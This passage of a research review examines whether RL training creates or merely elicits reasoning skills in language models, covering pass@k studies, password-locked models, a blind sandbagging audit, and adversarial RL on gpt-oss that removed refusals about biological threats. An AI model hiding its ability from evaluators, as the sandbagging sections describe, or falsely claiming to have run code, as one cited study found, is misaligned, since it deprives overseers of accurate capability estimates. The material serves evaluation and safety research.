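On MATH500, power sampling recovered 25.2 of the 28.9 points that GRPO added. Lowering the temperature alone recovered 19.4, so about two thirds of the apparent gain from RL came from comparing it with very random sampling. Power sampling also scored higher than GRPO at every k above 1 and matched the base model's coverage at large k, so single answers can improve without a loss of coverage.

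The method uses nearly nine times the usual number of tokens. Versions in *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) and in a second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) need less computation because they concentrate the rewriting on places where the model is most uncertain. Karan and Du's largest win over GRPO, 59.8 points on HumanEval, is less impressive than it seems because it came from Phi-3.5-mini, where GRPO had barely improved MATH500 and had lowered the HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

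These results show that the base model could already produce most of the extra correct answers. They don't settle whether this is also true of the last few points on MATH500, and the two methods may solve different problems even though their averages are similar.

### Counting only correct reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to Pass@K and propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. They argue that RL promotes correct reasoning even though the reward checks only the answer, and that this resolves the conflict between earlier results.

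Suppose a base model gives the right answer in 1% of samples, but only 1% of those correct samples have sound reasoning. Its pass@256 is 92%, while its CoT-Pass@256 is 2.5%. An RL model that reasons correctly in 5% of samples would look only slightly better on pass@256 but much better on CoT-Pass@256.

Yue and colleagues partly answered this objection by reading the solutions and finding at least one sound one for most of the hard problems they checked. This shows that the model can reason correctly, but not how often it does. If only sound solutions counted, the curves could still cross at a much larger k, or not at any practical k. Checking this would require someone to judge thousands of chains of thought, and a lenient judge would count some lucky guesses as sound.

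### Longer training and other tasks

The best-known case that RL can give a model new abilities comes from ProRL, an RL recipe designed for long runs. ProRL uses GRPO with measures to keep the output varied, including a KL penalty against a reference copy of the model that the trainers periodically replace. In Wu and colleagues' summary of the argument, RL typically sharpens existing abilities in fields where the base model was already well trained, and can add much more in other fields.

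Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, partly confirm the claim. Of the 48 problems that ProRL's second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version stayed ahead of its base model up to the largest number of samples tested. But the second version also lost 113 problems outside mathematics. Prolonged training can therefore leave a model able to solve more problems of some kinds but fewer overall.

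Longer training alone is not enough to produce new abilities. Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run for 300 steps, and pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. The tasks and the starting checkpoint also matter. RL has taught a model to solve a family of puzzles on which its pass@128 was initially zero, and some curricula raise pass@256. In models trained from scratch, sharpening appears only when SFT comes before RL.

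Tool use might be another exception. To find the nationality of a film's director, a search agent must first find the director's name, then use it in a second search. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows up to T rounds of searching. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 search questions, then gave each model 64 attempts at each of 100 problems of three kinds, with up to five rounds per attempt.

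| Type of problem | Solved before RL | Solved after RL | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the RL model's lead grew as k increased, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what an agent can do.

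These counts are too small to be conclusive. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Even on mathematics, which the training did not include, three problems were gained and three were lost. Pooling the two search rows gives stronger evidence, with ten gains and two losses. A split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time under the same assumption.

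A comparison with SFT also suggests that RL can give broader coverage on dependent searches. After both agents had trained on the same 200 questions, the RL agent solved nine problems that the SFT agent missed, while the reverse was true of only one. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, so neither method always gives broader coverage.

Zhai and colleagues' own explanation is close to sharpening. In their analysis, RL shifts the agent toward search strategies the base model already used, and mainly improves how the agent reasons with what it finds.

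### Do the decisive steps already exist?

A success rate doesn't show what a model did differently. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, looked more closely at 20 released RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all built on models that already wrote long chains of thought. Each model answered physics and mathematics problems eight times under a token limit. Yang divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

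change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach.

Finishing is the part of the gain that comes from answering before the limit, and reliability is the part that comes from being right once finished. Reach is the RL model's score on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the base model's score on problems where the RL model finished all eight and got every one wrong. The subtraction is needed because either model can miss a problem eight times by chance.

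At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change. In 16 of the 20 cases, the base model already finished almost every answer at the limit used in RL training. In those 16 cases, reliability added an average of 3.2 points on physics, and finishing added 0.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

Yang then checked 144 cases in which only the RL model had solved a physics problem. In 121 of them, the base model got 56 more attempts at the problem, and it solved 87. Of the remaining 34, 22 disappeared when both models answered again, nine came from differences in the form of the answer, and three were real. Two of the 23 cases outside this group were also real, so 5 of the 144 held up.

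To see what makes an RL answer succeed, Yang took 40 problems that the base model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the RL model solved more often. Yang used one language model to compare a right RL answer with a wrong base answer and identify the step that made the difference, and a second to look for that step in the base model's other answers. All 26 steps judged decisive appeared in the base model's samples. In 17 cases, even its wrong answers contained the step but failed to carry it through.

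Language models can misjudge whether an RL answer contains a step that the base answer lacks. In a separate random sample, a human reader upheld only 10 of 26 such claims. Nine of those ten steps appeared elsewhere in the base model's samples. This supports the view that RL mostly makes models use familiar steps more reliably, at least when distillation has already broadened the starting model.

### Formatting, habits and real improvement

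Some apparent gains in reasoning are only better formatting. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined this inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained one autoencoder on the base model and all the RL checkpoints, then froze it so they could follow the same features throughout training. The features that grew most responded to paragraph breaks, mathematical delimiters, arithmetic operators and the start of new steps.

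The team scored answers in two ways. Strict scoring required the correct result in the required tags or box, while lenient scoring accepted it in any form. During a short RL run, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but lenient accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Most of the rewarded gain therefore came from putting answers in the required format. Strengthening the features that grew during RL in the model before RL gave about the same scores, 19.2% strict and 33.3% lenient.

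Longer training did more. After 2,000 further steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that formatting cannot explain.

Du and colleagues also took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but solved after RL. They sampled the base model 64 times on each, and it solved all 29. This is clear evidence of sharpening on those problems, but they were not difficult for the base model, which already solved them in 23.5% of single attempts on average. The experiment provides little evidence about problems that a model solves once in thousands of attempts.

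Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, found a mixture of old habits and further learning in the weights of Qwen3-0.6B. Before RL, they used the model's own answers, without rewards, to identify six directions of weight change to which its output was especially sensitive. Forty steps of GRPO then raised accuracy on unseen MATH problems by about 26 points. The part of the weight change along those six directions reproduced 15.7 points and nearly all the growth in answer length. The remaining weight changes added 8.3 to 11.7 points and made the model better at recovering from errors placed in its working. The team attributes the effects of the six directions to the release of existing habits. The remaining gains are harder to explain that way, but they do not by themselves show that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before.

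### New procedures from familiar steps

Researchers can't rule out that a public language model's apparently new method was in its pre-training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed this uncertainty by training a small transformer on an artificial grammar. Its rules replace a letter with a string, or the string with the letter. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and finally "a". The pre-training data contained only chains of single replacements, chosen at random.

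In the RL stage, the model received a string and had to reduce it to a particular letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended on the format and the final letter, but not on whether the steps followed the grammar. Solving harder problems one replacement at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a".

On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model solved some problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Early in training, it mainly got better at single replacements. Valid shortcuts that combine successive replacements became common later and overtook single replacements after about 12,500 training iterations. The model also increasingly reused shortcuts it had already found.

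Fine-tuning only on successful answers, much as STaR does, brought faster improvement at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. As on parity, this method copied the bad steps in successful answers, while GRPO could also learn from failures.

However, shortcuts emerged reliably only if the pre-training data often contained several contractions in a row. Pre-training on just as many contractions scattered among other steps did not work as well. RL built the shortcuts from sequences that the model had partly learned.

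The team found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B had to simplify logic circuits. After SFT taught it to remove one gate at a time, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fit within the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. All of these solutions used a valid shortcut. The model also correctly applied one type of shortcut in seven of nine circuits, although neither SFT nor the RL problems had required it.

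This is the strongest evidence here that RL can build a procedure the base model did not have in practice. But many of the training problems fit within the limit, so the model had successes to learn from at the start. The result does not show that RL could have started with only the hardest problems.

### Facts and definitions

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can read more of a base model's rare correct answers to find out how often the reasoning is sound. They can repeat the tool-use experiment with more questions to see whether its small gains persist. They can also test whether long training adds more problems to the set a model can solve than it removes, although the answer may differ between tasks.

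Other disagreements depend on how many attempts the model is allowed. Zhai and colleagues formally define an agent's capability as what it can solve with unlimited attempts. Because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, an ordinary base model can already solve any problem with a finite answer by that definition, so RL cannot expand its capability. Their experiment instead allowed 64 attempts. RL can expand capability under that limit, but any expansion measured is specific to 64 attempts.

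If the base model produces an answer once in a million tries, nearly every study described here would count that answer as absent, though it would almost certainly appear in ten million tries. If RL makes the answer common, it has raised the probability of something the base model could already produce, but it has also made solvable a problem that was unsolvable in practice. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the definition of "new", so more data would not settle it.

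Researchers also disagree about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues mainly ask whether the base model can solve the problem at all, Yang looks for new steps, and Abdulsalam and colleagues count new combinations of known steps. In the grammar experiment, the base model had learned each individual replacement but could not fit the long solution into 256 tokens. Abdulsalam and colleagues count the shorter solution as a new strategy, while Yang's method would classify much of the same improvement as finishing within the token limit.

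## Models with a known hidden skill

Researchers disagree about whether RL creates abilities or only brings them out, partly because nobody knows exactly what a public base model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by deliberately hiding skills, training language models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and badly otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so researchers can measure how much of the skill a method recovers without it.

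Researchers also use these models to test the methods developers use to look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods. Evaluators either prompt a version of the model that does not refuse requests, or fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. If both methods miss an ability, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards.

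### How to lock a skill

For three of their four main tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a strong model to be better at the task, then trained a much weaker model to imitate it. For the fourth, multiple-choice questions, they used the correct answers instead of a fine-tuned model's. The weak model attempted the problems but did them badly. They then trained the strong base model to give the strong answers when the prompt contained a password and the weak answers otherwise. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and four fifths of the weak examples contained some other phrase in its place, so the model had to learn the exact wording.

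| Task | Problems | Strong and weak starting models | Skill recovered by SFT on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek 7B, Pythia 1B | nearly all |
| MATH | 12,500 | DeepSeek 7B, Pythia 1B | nearly all |
| Explaining a bug in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek 7B, Pythia 1B | well short of all |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Mistral 7B, Pythia 7B | nearly all |

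On the tasks with long answers, training on a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information. Training on one subject or difficulty level usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password.

Training recovered only part of the hidden skill when the demonstrations were poor or hard for the model to imitate. For bug explanations, the team used reference explanations as demonstrations, but the strong model had been trained with RL, which worked better than SFT on those references. Training on the strong model's own explanations closed the gap. Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked model's accuracy above Llama's but not to its own real level, however many the team used. This matters for safety testing because evaluators may have no expert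 demonstrations of a dangerous skill. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for such skills by training it on answers from an earlier Claude, and that their own result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such tests.

### Rewards without demonstrations

The team then trained the locked models using only a reward of 1 or 0 for each answer. In expert iteration, a method similar to STaR, the model answers 640 problems in each of 50 rounds and trains on the best 64 answers, with ties broken at random. In DPO (direct preference optimization), the model gives two answers to a problem and is trained to prefer the one that scored higher. Expert iteration and a repeated version of DPO recovered most of the hidden skill on code and bug explanations. Results on MATH were worse because the locked model was imitating Pythia 1B, which almost never solves such problems.

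The weak answers matter so much because of how expert iteration selects its training data. If 2% of the answers are right, a round yields about 13 right ones. The 64 answers kept for training are those 13 plus 51 wrong ones, so the batch is about 20% right, ten times the original share. If the success rate is one in a million, the whole run of 32,000 answers has only a 3% chance of containing even one success. Every batch would then almost certainly consist of wrong answers chosen at random, and the model would learn to keep doing what it already does.

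In the most extreme case, the team trained the model to write random tokens whenever the password was missing. RL on rewards alone could not recover the skill because it found no good answers to reinforce, although one DPO run surprised the team by rising above chance after its first round. SFT on a few good demonstrations still unlocked these models, and needed only slightly more examples than with the other locks.

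RL also failed on the seven-digit multiplication models that Tsilivis and colleagues trained, but so had supervised training on worked examples. If correct answers are available to train on, supervised training can distinguish a model that lacks a skill from one that has it but never shows it, which a reward curve cannot do.

The demonstrations do not have to be very good. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a locked model on a few answers from Pythia 7B, a weak model though better than Pythia 1B, before starting RL, the RL often reached high accuracy in fewer steps. This worked best when they stopped the supervised stage earlier than they would have if they had chosen the stopping point by accuracy on held-out problems.

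### A blind audit

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could identify locked models without being told. Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability. A red team prepared five models, two of them locked, and a blue team had to identify those two without knowing how any of the models had been trained.

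Both locked models came from Llama-3.3-70B and imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar did so on many kinds of task, while Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. Oak's password was a two-space indent in the descriptions of its tools, and with the usual four spaces it did badly. The three honest models had odd habits, such as double negatives, or other features meant to attract suspicion.

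The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It missed that Cedar was sandbagging, calling it "the only model that should be deployed", and suspected all three honest models. One of these was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. Prompting was a poor guide, since it improved some honest models more than it improved Cedar.

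In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models. For each test, they took one correct solution written by a Claude model and trained the models on it many times. Cedar's scores jumped and the team identified it, but the team's total rose only to two models out of five. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

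Oak's password, however, raised the same score by only 13 points, so training on the demonstration did more than remove the lock. It probably also improved how Oak handled the exercises in general, and the auditors kept the best-scoring stage of training, which would inflate any gain. One honest model gained 10 points on a science test in the same way. A large gain after light training shows that the first score was too low, but not why.

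Training on other tasks did not reliably help. Cedar improved on most tests after training on one solution to a different test, because its lock was broad. Oak barely changed unless the demonstration came from the hacking exercises. An evaluator who trains a model on harmless tasks and then tests it on a dangerous one could miss a narrow lock like Oak's.

Taylor and colleagues suggest RL for tasks where nobody can write a good demonstration but someone can judge an answer, but did not test this. They add that a model might itself avoid the behavior that RL is meant to reward, in which case failed training would again be weak evidence about its ability.

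### RL as a test before release

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI used RL in this way to try to make the model as dangerous as possible (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with good engineers and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They continued the model's RL training with rewards for complying with unsafe requests, for biology tasks that allowed web browsing, and for hacking exercises.

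On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer. After RL it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Reading the zero as ignorance would have been a serious mistake, because the team could remove the refusals. Some of the gains in biology also came from greater skill, but the model remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training on data made for that purpose.

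RL on 264 cybersecurity exercises had little effect. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, the model scored 0% both before and after RL unless it received hints. The model did not refuse these tasks, and most of its failures were general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a good approach.

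This zero is harder to interpret than the one in biology. The RL stage used the shorter exercises, so the result shows that practice on those did not carry over to the networks. Training on the networks themselves might not have helped either, if no attempt ever succeeded. The team tried alternatives on the exercises, including SFT on a stronger model's successful solutions, and none added more than four points. This makes a large hidden skill on the exercises less likely, since demonstrations usually unlocked the password-locked models.

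Wallace and colleagues warn that they may still have underestimated the model, because their training data were limited and their tools simple. They also had no password to unlock the model's full ability and check their estimate against it. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They are better evidence of how gpt-oss compares with other available models than of a firm upper limit on what it could do.

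### What a lock looks like inside

Many artificial locks appear to be simple. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and installed locks by prompting, fine-tuning and RL, among other methods. According to the paper, early layers carry a signal to underperform along a single direction of the model's internal activity, and a later layer uses that signal before the answer is determined. Resetting that direction at one layer to the value it has when the model answers honestly recovered the skill in 28 of 33 runs with these three kinds of lock. The median recovery was 96% on questions held back for testing.

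*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) used a similar intervention on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance, about as much as fine-tuning. The intervention also worked on a model that had learned through RL to underperform. It was less reliable for writing code, where one general-purpose model recovered little and wrote less fluently afterwards.

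Other locks are meant to be harder to open. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a lock made by training the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. It also notes that writing the start of the model's answer for it brings back part of a locked skill. This needs no training, so evaluators can try it first.

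### Hidden, weak or absent

Even if a skill hidden by fine-tuning returns after one demonstration, a skill that pre-training left weak may be harder to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they first trained the strong model to do the task well, which may have made the skill unusually easy to reach. Their weak model had also learned to imitate the strong one, so it produced some good answers for RL to reinforce, but a real model might produce none.

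They checked one of these concerns with small transformers that had to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some learned the full skill before acquiring the lock, while others trained with the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number was still small. The locks may also have been fragile, since even training on the weak model's bad answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four main tasks. This effect was too small to explain the main results.

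Training a model to lose a skill can hide the skill rather than remove it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compared models trained to lose a skill, such as Korean or multiplication, with new models trained from scratch to imitate them. Both behaved as if they lacked the skill, but under fine-tuning the original models relearned it quickly and the imitators much more slowly. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) left texts related to biological threats out of pre-training. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge.

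The amount of training needed can therefore help to tell a hidden skill from a missing one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a measure. For each of n training examples, they take the model's loss just before it learns from that example and subtract L, the final model's average loss on new examples:

EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example i before learning from it − L).

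Suppose a model's loss starts 10 units above its final level. If one example brings it down, the excess loss adds up to 10. If another model's loss falls steadily between the same two levels over 1,000 examples, the total is about 5,000. *Bits That Count* applied this measure to real language models and found that bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to the same level, sometimes only a few bits from a single example.

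Very little training can also bring out skills that nobody locked. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning by adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found something similar for behaviors. An earlier search through many prompts had shown that a Qwen model sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but had found no prompt that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues added a small set of weights to the model and trained them on examples of each behavior. When they updated only 5% of those weights, the false claims about code reached 64% of the level that updating all of them produced, while the other two behaviors stayed at zero. When they updated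 all the added weights, the model could learn any of the three behaviors, so the difference disappeared.

Like password-locked models, these natural cases need little training, but not every weak skill is like them. A locked model can already carry out each step of a solution accurately, so training only has to change when it does so. Much the same was true of the well-trained parity models. But a model that has half-learned a long calculation, and gets one step in twenty wrong, has no finished skill to unlock. RL would have to make the steps themselves more accurate, and how easily it unlocks a password-locked model is little evidence of whether it can do that.

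## Models trained from scratch: how little pre-training is enough

Two teams tested how much pre-training RL needs when a model's skills are only partly developed. Both pre-trained their own models, so they knew what was in the training data. Bansal and colleagues saved one model at many points during pre-training and ran RL from each. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated every pre-training problem themselves, so they could control which kinds of problem a model was trained on before RL.

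### RL after four billion tokens

Bansal and colleagues trained their main model, which has 1 billion parameters and the OLMo2 architecture, on 50 billion tokens from a collection selected for quality. About 60% was web pages and instruction data, 20% was mathematics and 7% was Wikipedia, with smaller amounts from scientific papers and question-and-answer sites. By a common rule of thumb, a model of this size makes the best use of its training compute at about 20 billion tokens, so the early checkpoints were undertrained by ordinary standards.

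From each checkpoint, the team ran RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL. All three used OpenMathInstruct, a collection of problems modelled on GSM8K and MATH, with an average of 23 written solutions each. SFT normally used one solution per problem, while RL used only the final answer. GRPO sampled 32 rollouts per problem, and every run continued until accuracy levelled off.

After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, the base model solved about 2% of GSM8K's test problems in one attempt, even with eight worked examples in the prompt. After RL on the GSM8K-like problems, it solved about 18% with no examples. If mathematics made up a constant share of the pre-training data, this checkpoint had been trained on about 0.8 billion tokens of it before RL.

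GRPO can learn from a success rate of 2%. If every problem had that success rate, 48% of groups of 32 answers would contain at least one right answer. The real share was probably lower, because problems differ in difficulty and RL was run without the worked examples.

With about 10 billion or more tokens of pre-training, RL alone beat SFT alone on pass@1 and matched SFT followed by RL, even though it used no written solutions. All three did about equally well on pass@8 and pass@32. These results depend on how many solutions SFT uses. With all 23 or so solutions per problem, SFT alone did best on pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by RL did best on pass@1.

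### A rising reward and a failed run

After 4 to 10 billion tokens of pre-training, RL produced large gains on GSM8K with some random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices) and almost none with others. According to the project page, *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026), the team ran four seeds for these early checkpoints and reported the best. The 18% from the earliest checkpoint is therefore the best of four runs, and a single run may well achieve much less. If half of all seeds failed, at least one of four would still succeed 94% of the time.

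Bansal and colleagues compared two runs from the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, one with a good seed and one with a bad seed. Their training reward curves were almost identical. On held-out validation problems, the good run's reward rose above the bad run's, which reached only 10%. On GSM8K, the bad run barely improved pass@1 and lowered pass@32.

That 10% came from the format reward. A right answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer in the required format earned 0.1. A model that formats every answer correctly but gets every one wrong therefore averages 0.1. Such a model has learned only the answer format, but its reward could be mistaken for a rise in accuracy from 0 to 10%.

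GRPO also gives format more weight than its 0.1-point reward would imply. Suppose all 32 answers to a problem are wrong and half of them follow the format. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the formatted answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The advantages would be the same if half the answers were right and the rest earned nothing. When a model rarely solves anything, many of the early updates therefore reinforce format as strongly as they would reinforce correct answers.

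Format points alone do not explain why the two training curves matched. A run that solves 18% of its problems and formats the rest correctly earns about 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.26 per answer, while a run that earns only format points gets at most 0.1. To match that reward, the bad run must have solved some of the training problems, though it could not do the same on new ones. The team suggests on the project page that it learned superficial patterns or memorized answers. The runs went through the same problems ten times, which would have made memorizing easier.

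Developers can catch both problems by counting correct answers on held-out questions separately from the reward. By about 10 billion tokens, the results no longer depended on the seed.

### More mathematics or a larger model

On MATH, RL was less effective. It improved pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 by 5 to 10 points over the base checkpoints, so the model could evidently find some solutions on its own. But even at the end of pre-training, RL alone never matched SFT or SFT followed by RL, both of which train the model on written solutions.

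Bansal and colleagues tried two ways to close the gap. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens, and a new 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics, mixed in from the start. The larger model scored higher on MATH before and after RL, but RL added no more points to its score than it had to the small model's. RL added far more to the model trained with extra mathematics. For that model, RL alone matched SFT alone and came closer to SFT followed by RL.

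Adding data also took less compute than adding parameters. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the small model with 60 billion tokens needed less than a third of the compute of the larger model with 50 billion. However, the comparison may slightly understate the benefit of a larger model. The larger model had only 12.5 tokens per parameter, against 50 for the original model, so it may not have had enough data to use its extra capacity.

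The additional data also resembled the test problems. More than a billion of the tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, some written as conversations and others as programs. The result therefore resembles the parity experiments, in which RL amplified worked solutions from pre-training. It gives less reason to expect that general mathematical text would help as much.

The same caution applies to the figure of 4 billion tokens. As the team point out, typical web data contain much less than 20% mathematics, so a model trained on them would probably need many more tokens before RL worked. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports results for OLMo-2-7B, whose pre-training corpus is mostly web data. After pre-training on 34 billion tokens, 500 steps of RL with correct rewards raised its accuracy on synthetic grade-school arithmetic by an average of only 0.4 points. This model was seven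 times as large as the one in the Bansal study and had been trained on more than eight times as many tokens. A token count is therefore of little use without knowing what the tokens were, though the two experiments also used different problems and RL settings, which may explain part of the difference in results.

How much pre-training is enough depends on the task, even for one model. After 462 billion tokens of pre-training, the best RL runs brought OLMo-2-7B to 97.5% on questions that involved looking up invented facts, but to only 8.5% on the arithmetic questions.

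### Five rollouts or sixty-four

Bansal and colleagues tested whether sampling more answers per problem helps when a model rarely succeeds. They sampled 64 answers from OLMo2 1B to each GSM8K-like training problem, then built an easy set of 10,000 problems that the model had answered correctly at least 16 times and a hard set of 10,000 that it had answered correctly at most 8 times. They ran GRPO on each set with either 5 or 64 rollouts per problem.

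Training with 5 rollouts per problem and training with 64 ended at similar accuracy on both sets. With 64 rollouts, the model needed fewer problems to reach that accuracy but used more compute on each one. For a given amount of compute, 5 rollouts did better early in training, with the largest advantage in pass@8 on the hard set.

The formula for informative groups explains some of this. If the model solves each problem 5% of the time and generates 320 answers in total, 64 groups of five would include about 14 with both a success and a failure, while five groups of 64 would include about 5. Each larger group contains more successes and gives a less noisy comparison, but smaller groups spread the same number of answers over more problems.

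By the same formula, this advantage disappears when successes are very rare, though the experiment provides little evidence about that case. The team meant the hard set to stand in for an early checkpoint, but a problem that is hard for a fully trained model may require skills that an early checkpoint lacks entirely.

### What the starting accuracy predicts

Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and MATH. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers could measure pass@k before RL, which takes little compute, to judge whether RL is likely to help. The same pattern would appear if longer pre-training simply improved both scores, so it does not show that pass@k measures readiness for RL better than the number of pre-training tokens does.

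A single accuracy score before RL can be a poor guide to how much a model will gain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, two OLMo checkpoints both started at 3.5% on the synthetic arithmetic, but their best runs under the same RL ended at 8.5% and 55%. The last checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B's main pre-training stage, after 3.9 trillion tokens, started at only 2.5% and gained 79.5 points on average. These starting scores came from greedy decoding, which can miss solutions that sampling would find, as it did on parity and multiplication. Pass@k might have differed between the checkpoints, so these results are a reason to doubt greedy accuracy more than pass@k.

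Pre-training loss may also predict how well a model performs after RL. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They fine-tuned the models on reasoning traces made of chess moves, then ran GRPO on puzzles with a reward for finding the entire correct line. Models with lower loss on unseen games before RL tended to solve more puzzles afterwards. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest RL compute budget tested and 0.99 at the largest. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

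A similar pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on mathematical text and tested at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Loss is easy to measure during pre-training, but it can indicate ability only when measured on text that resembles the task.

In the chess study, RL could improve weak checkpoints, but when the total budget was small, almost all of it was better used for pre-training. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A checkpoint may therefore be good enough for RL to work long before it is worth switching from pre-training to RL.

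### Expansion when RL comes first

Bansal and colleagues also offer an explanation for part of the dispute over pass@k. When they ran RL directly on a base checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. With SFT first, pass@32 rose sharply during SFT and then fell slightly during RL, while pass@1 kept rising. By the definitions used here, RL produced expansion when run alone and sharpening when run after SFT.

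They attribute this to SFT having already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so that RL concentrated on the best of them, whereas a model that had seen no solutions had more to discover. The chess experiments, in which SFT always came first, partly support this. Shen and colleagues found that pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL in their larger models, although it rose in the smallest model they tested for this. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes promoted correct moves to which the fine-tuned model had given less than 5% probability, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. These gains and losses can offset each other, leaving pass@16 unchanged.

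However, expansion measured with only 32 samples is a modest claim. Suppose RL raises the success rate on a problem from 0.5% to 20%. Pass@32 then rises from 15% to 99.9%, which looks like a new ability, but pass@1024 was already 99.4% before RL. Yue and colleagues drew up to 1,024 samples, and with that many, some of the gains seen at 32 samples might count as sharpening. RL can also raise pass@32 more easily from a base checkpoint's low level than from the higher level reached by SFT. On GSM8K, the two routes ended at about the same pass@32.

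Skipping SFT also preserved the model's general abilities. On six tests unrelated to mathematics, SFT lowered average scores by 4 to 8 points, while RL left them almost unchanged. The team therefore combined the two methods by computing an SFT update and an RL update from the same weights at each step and applying their average. This kept the general abilities intact and gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but pass@1 was lower than with either method alone.

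### Arithmetic problems of known length

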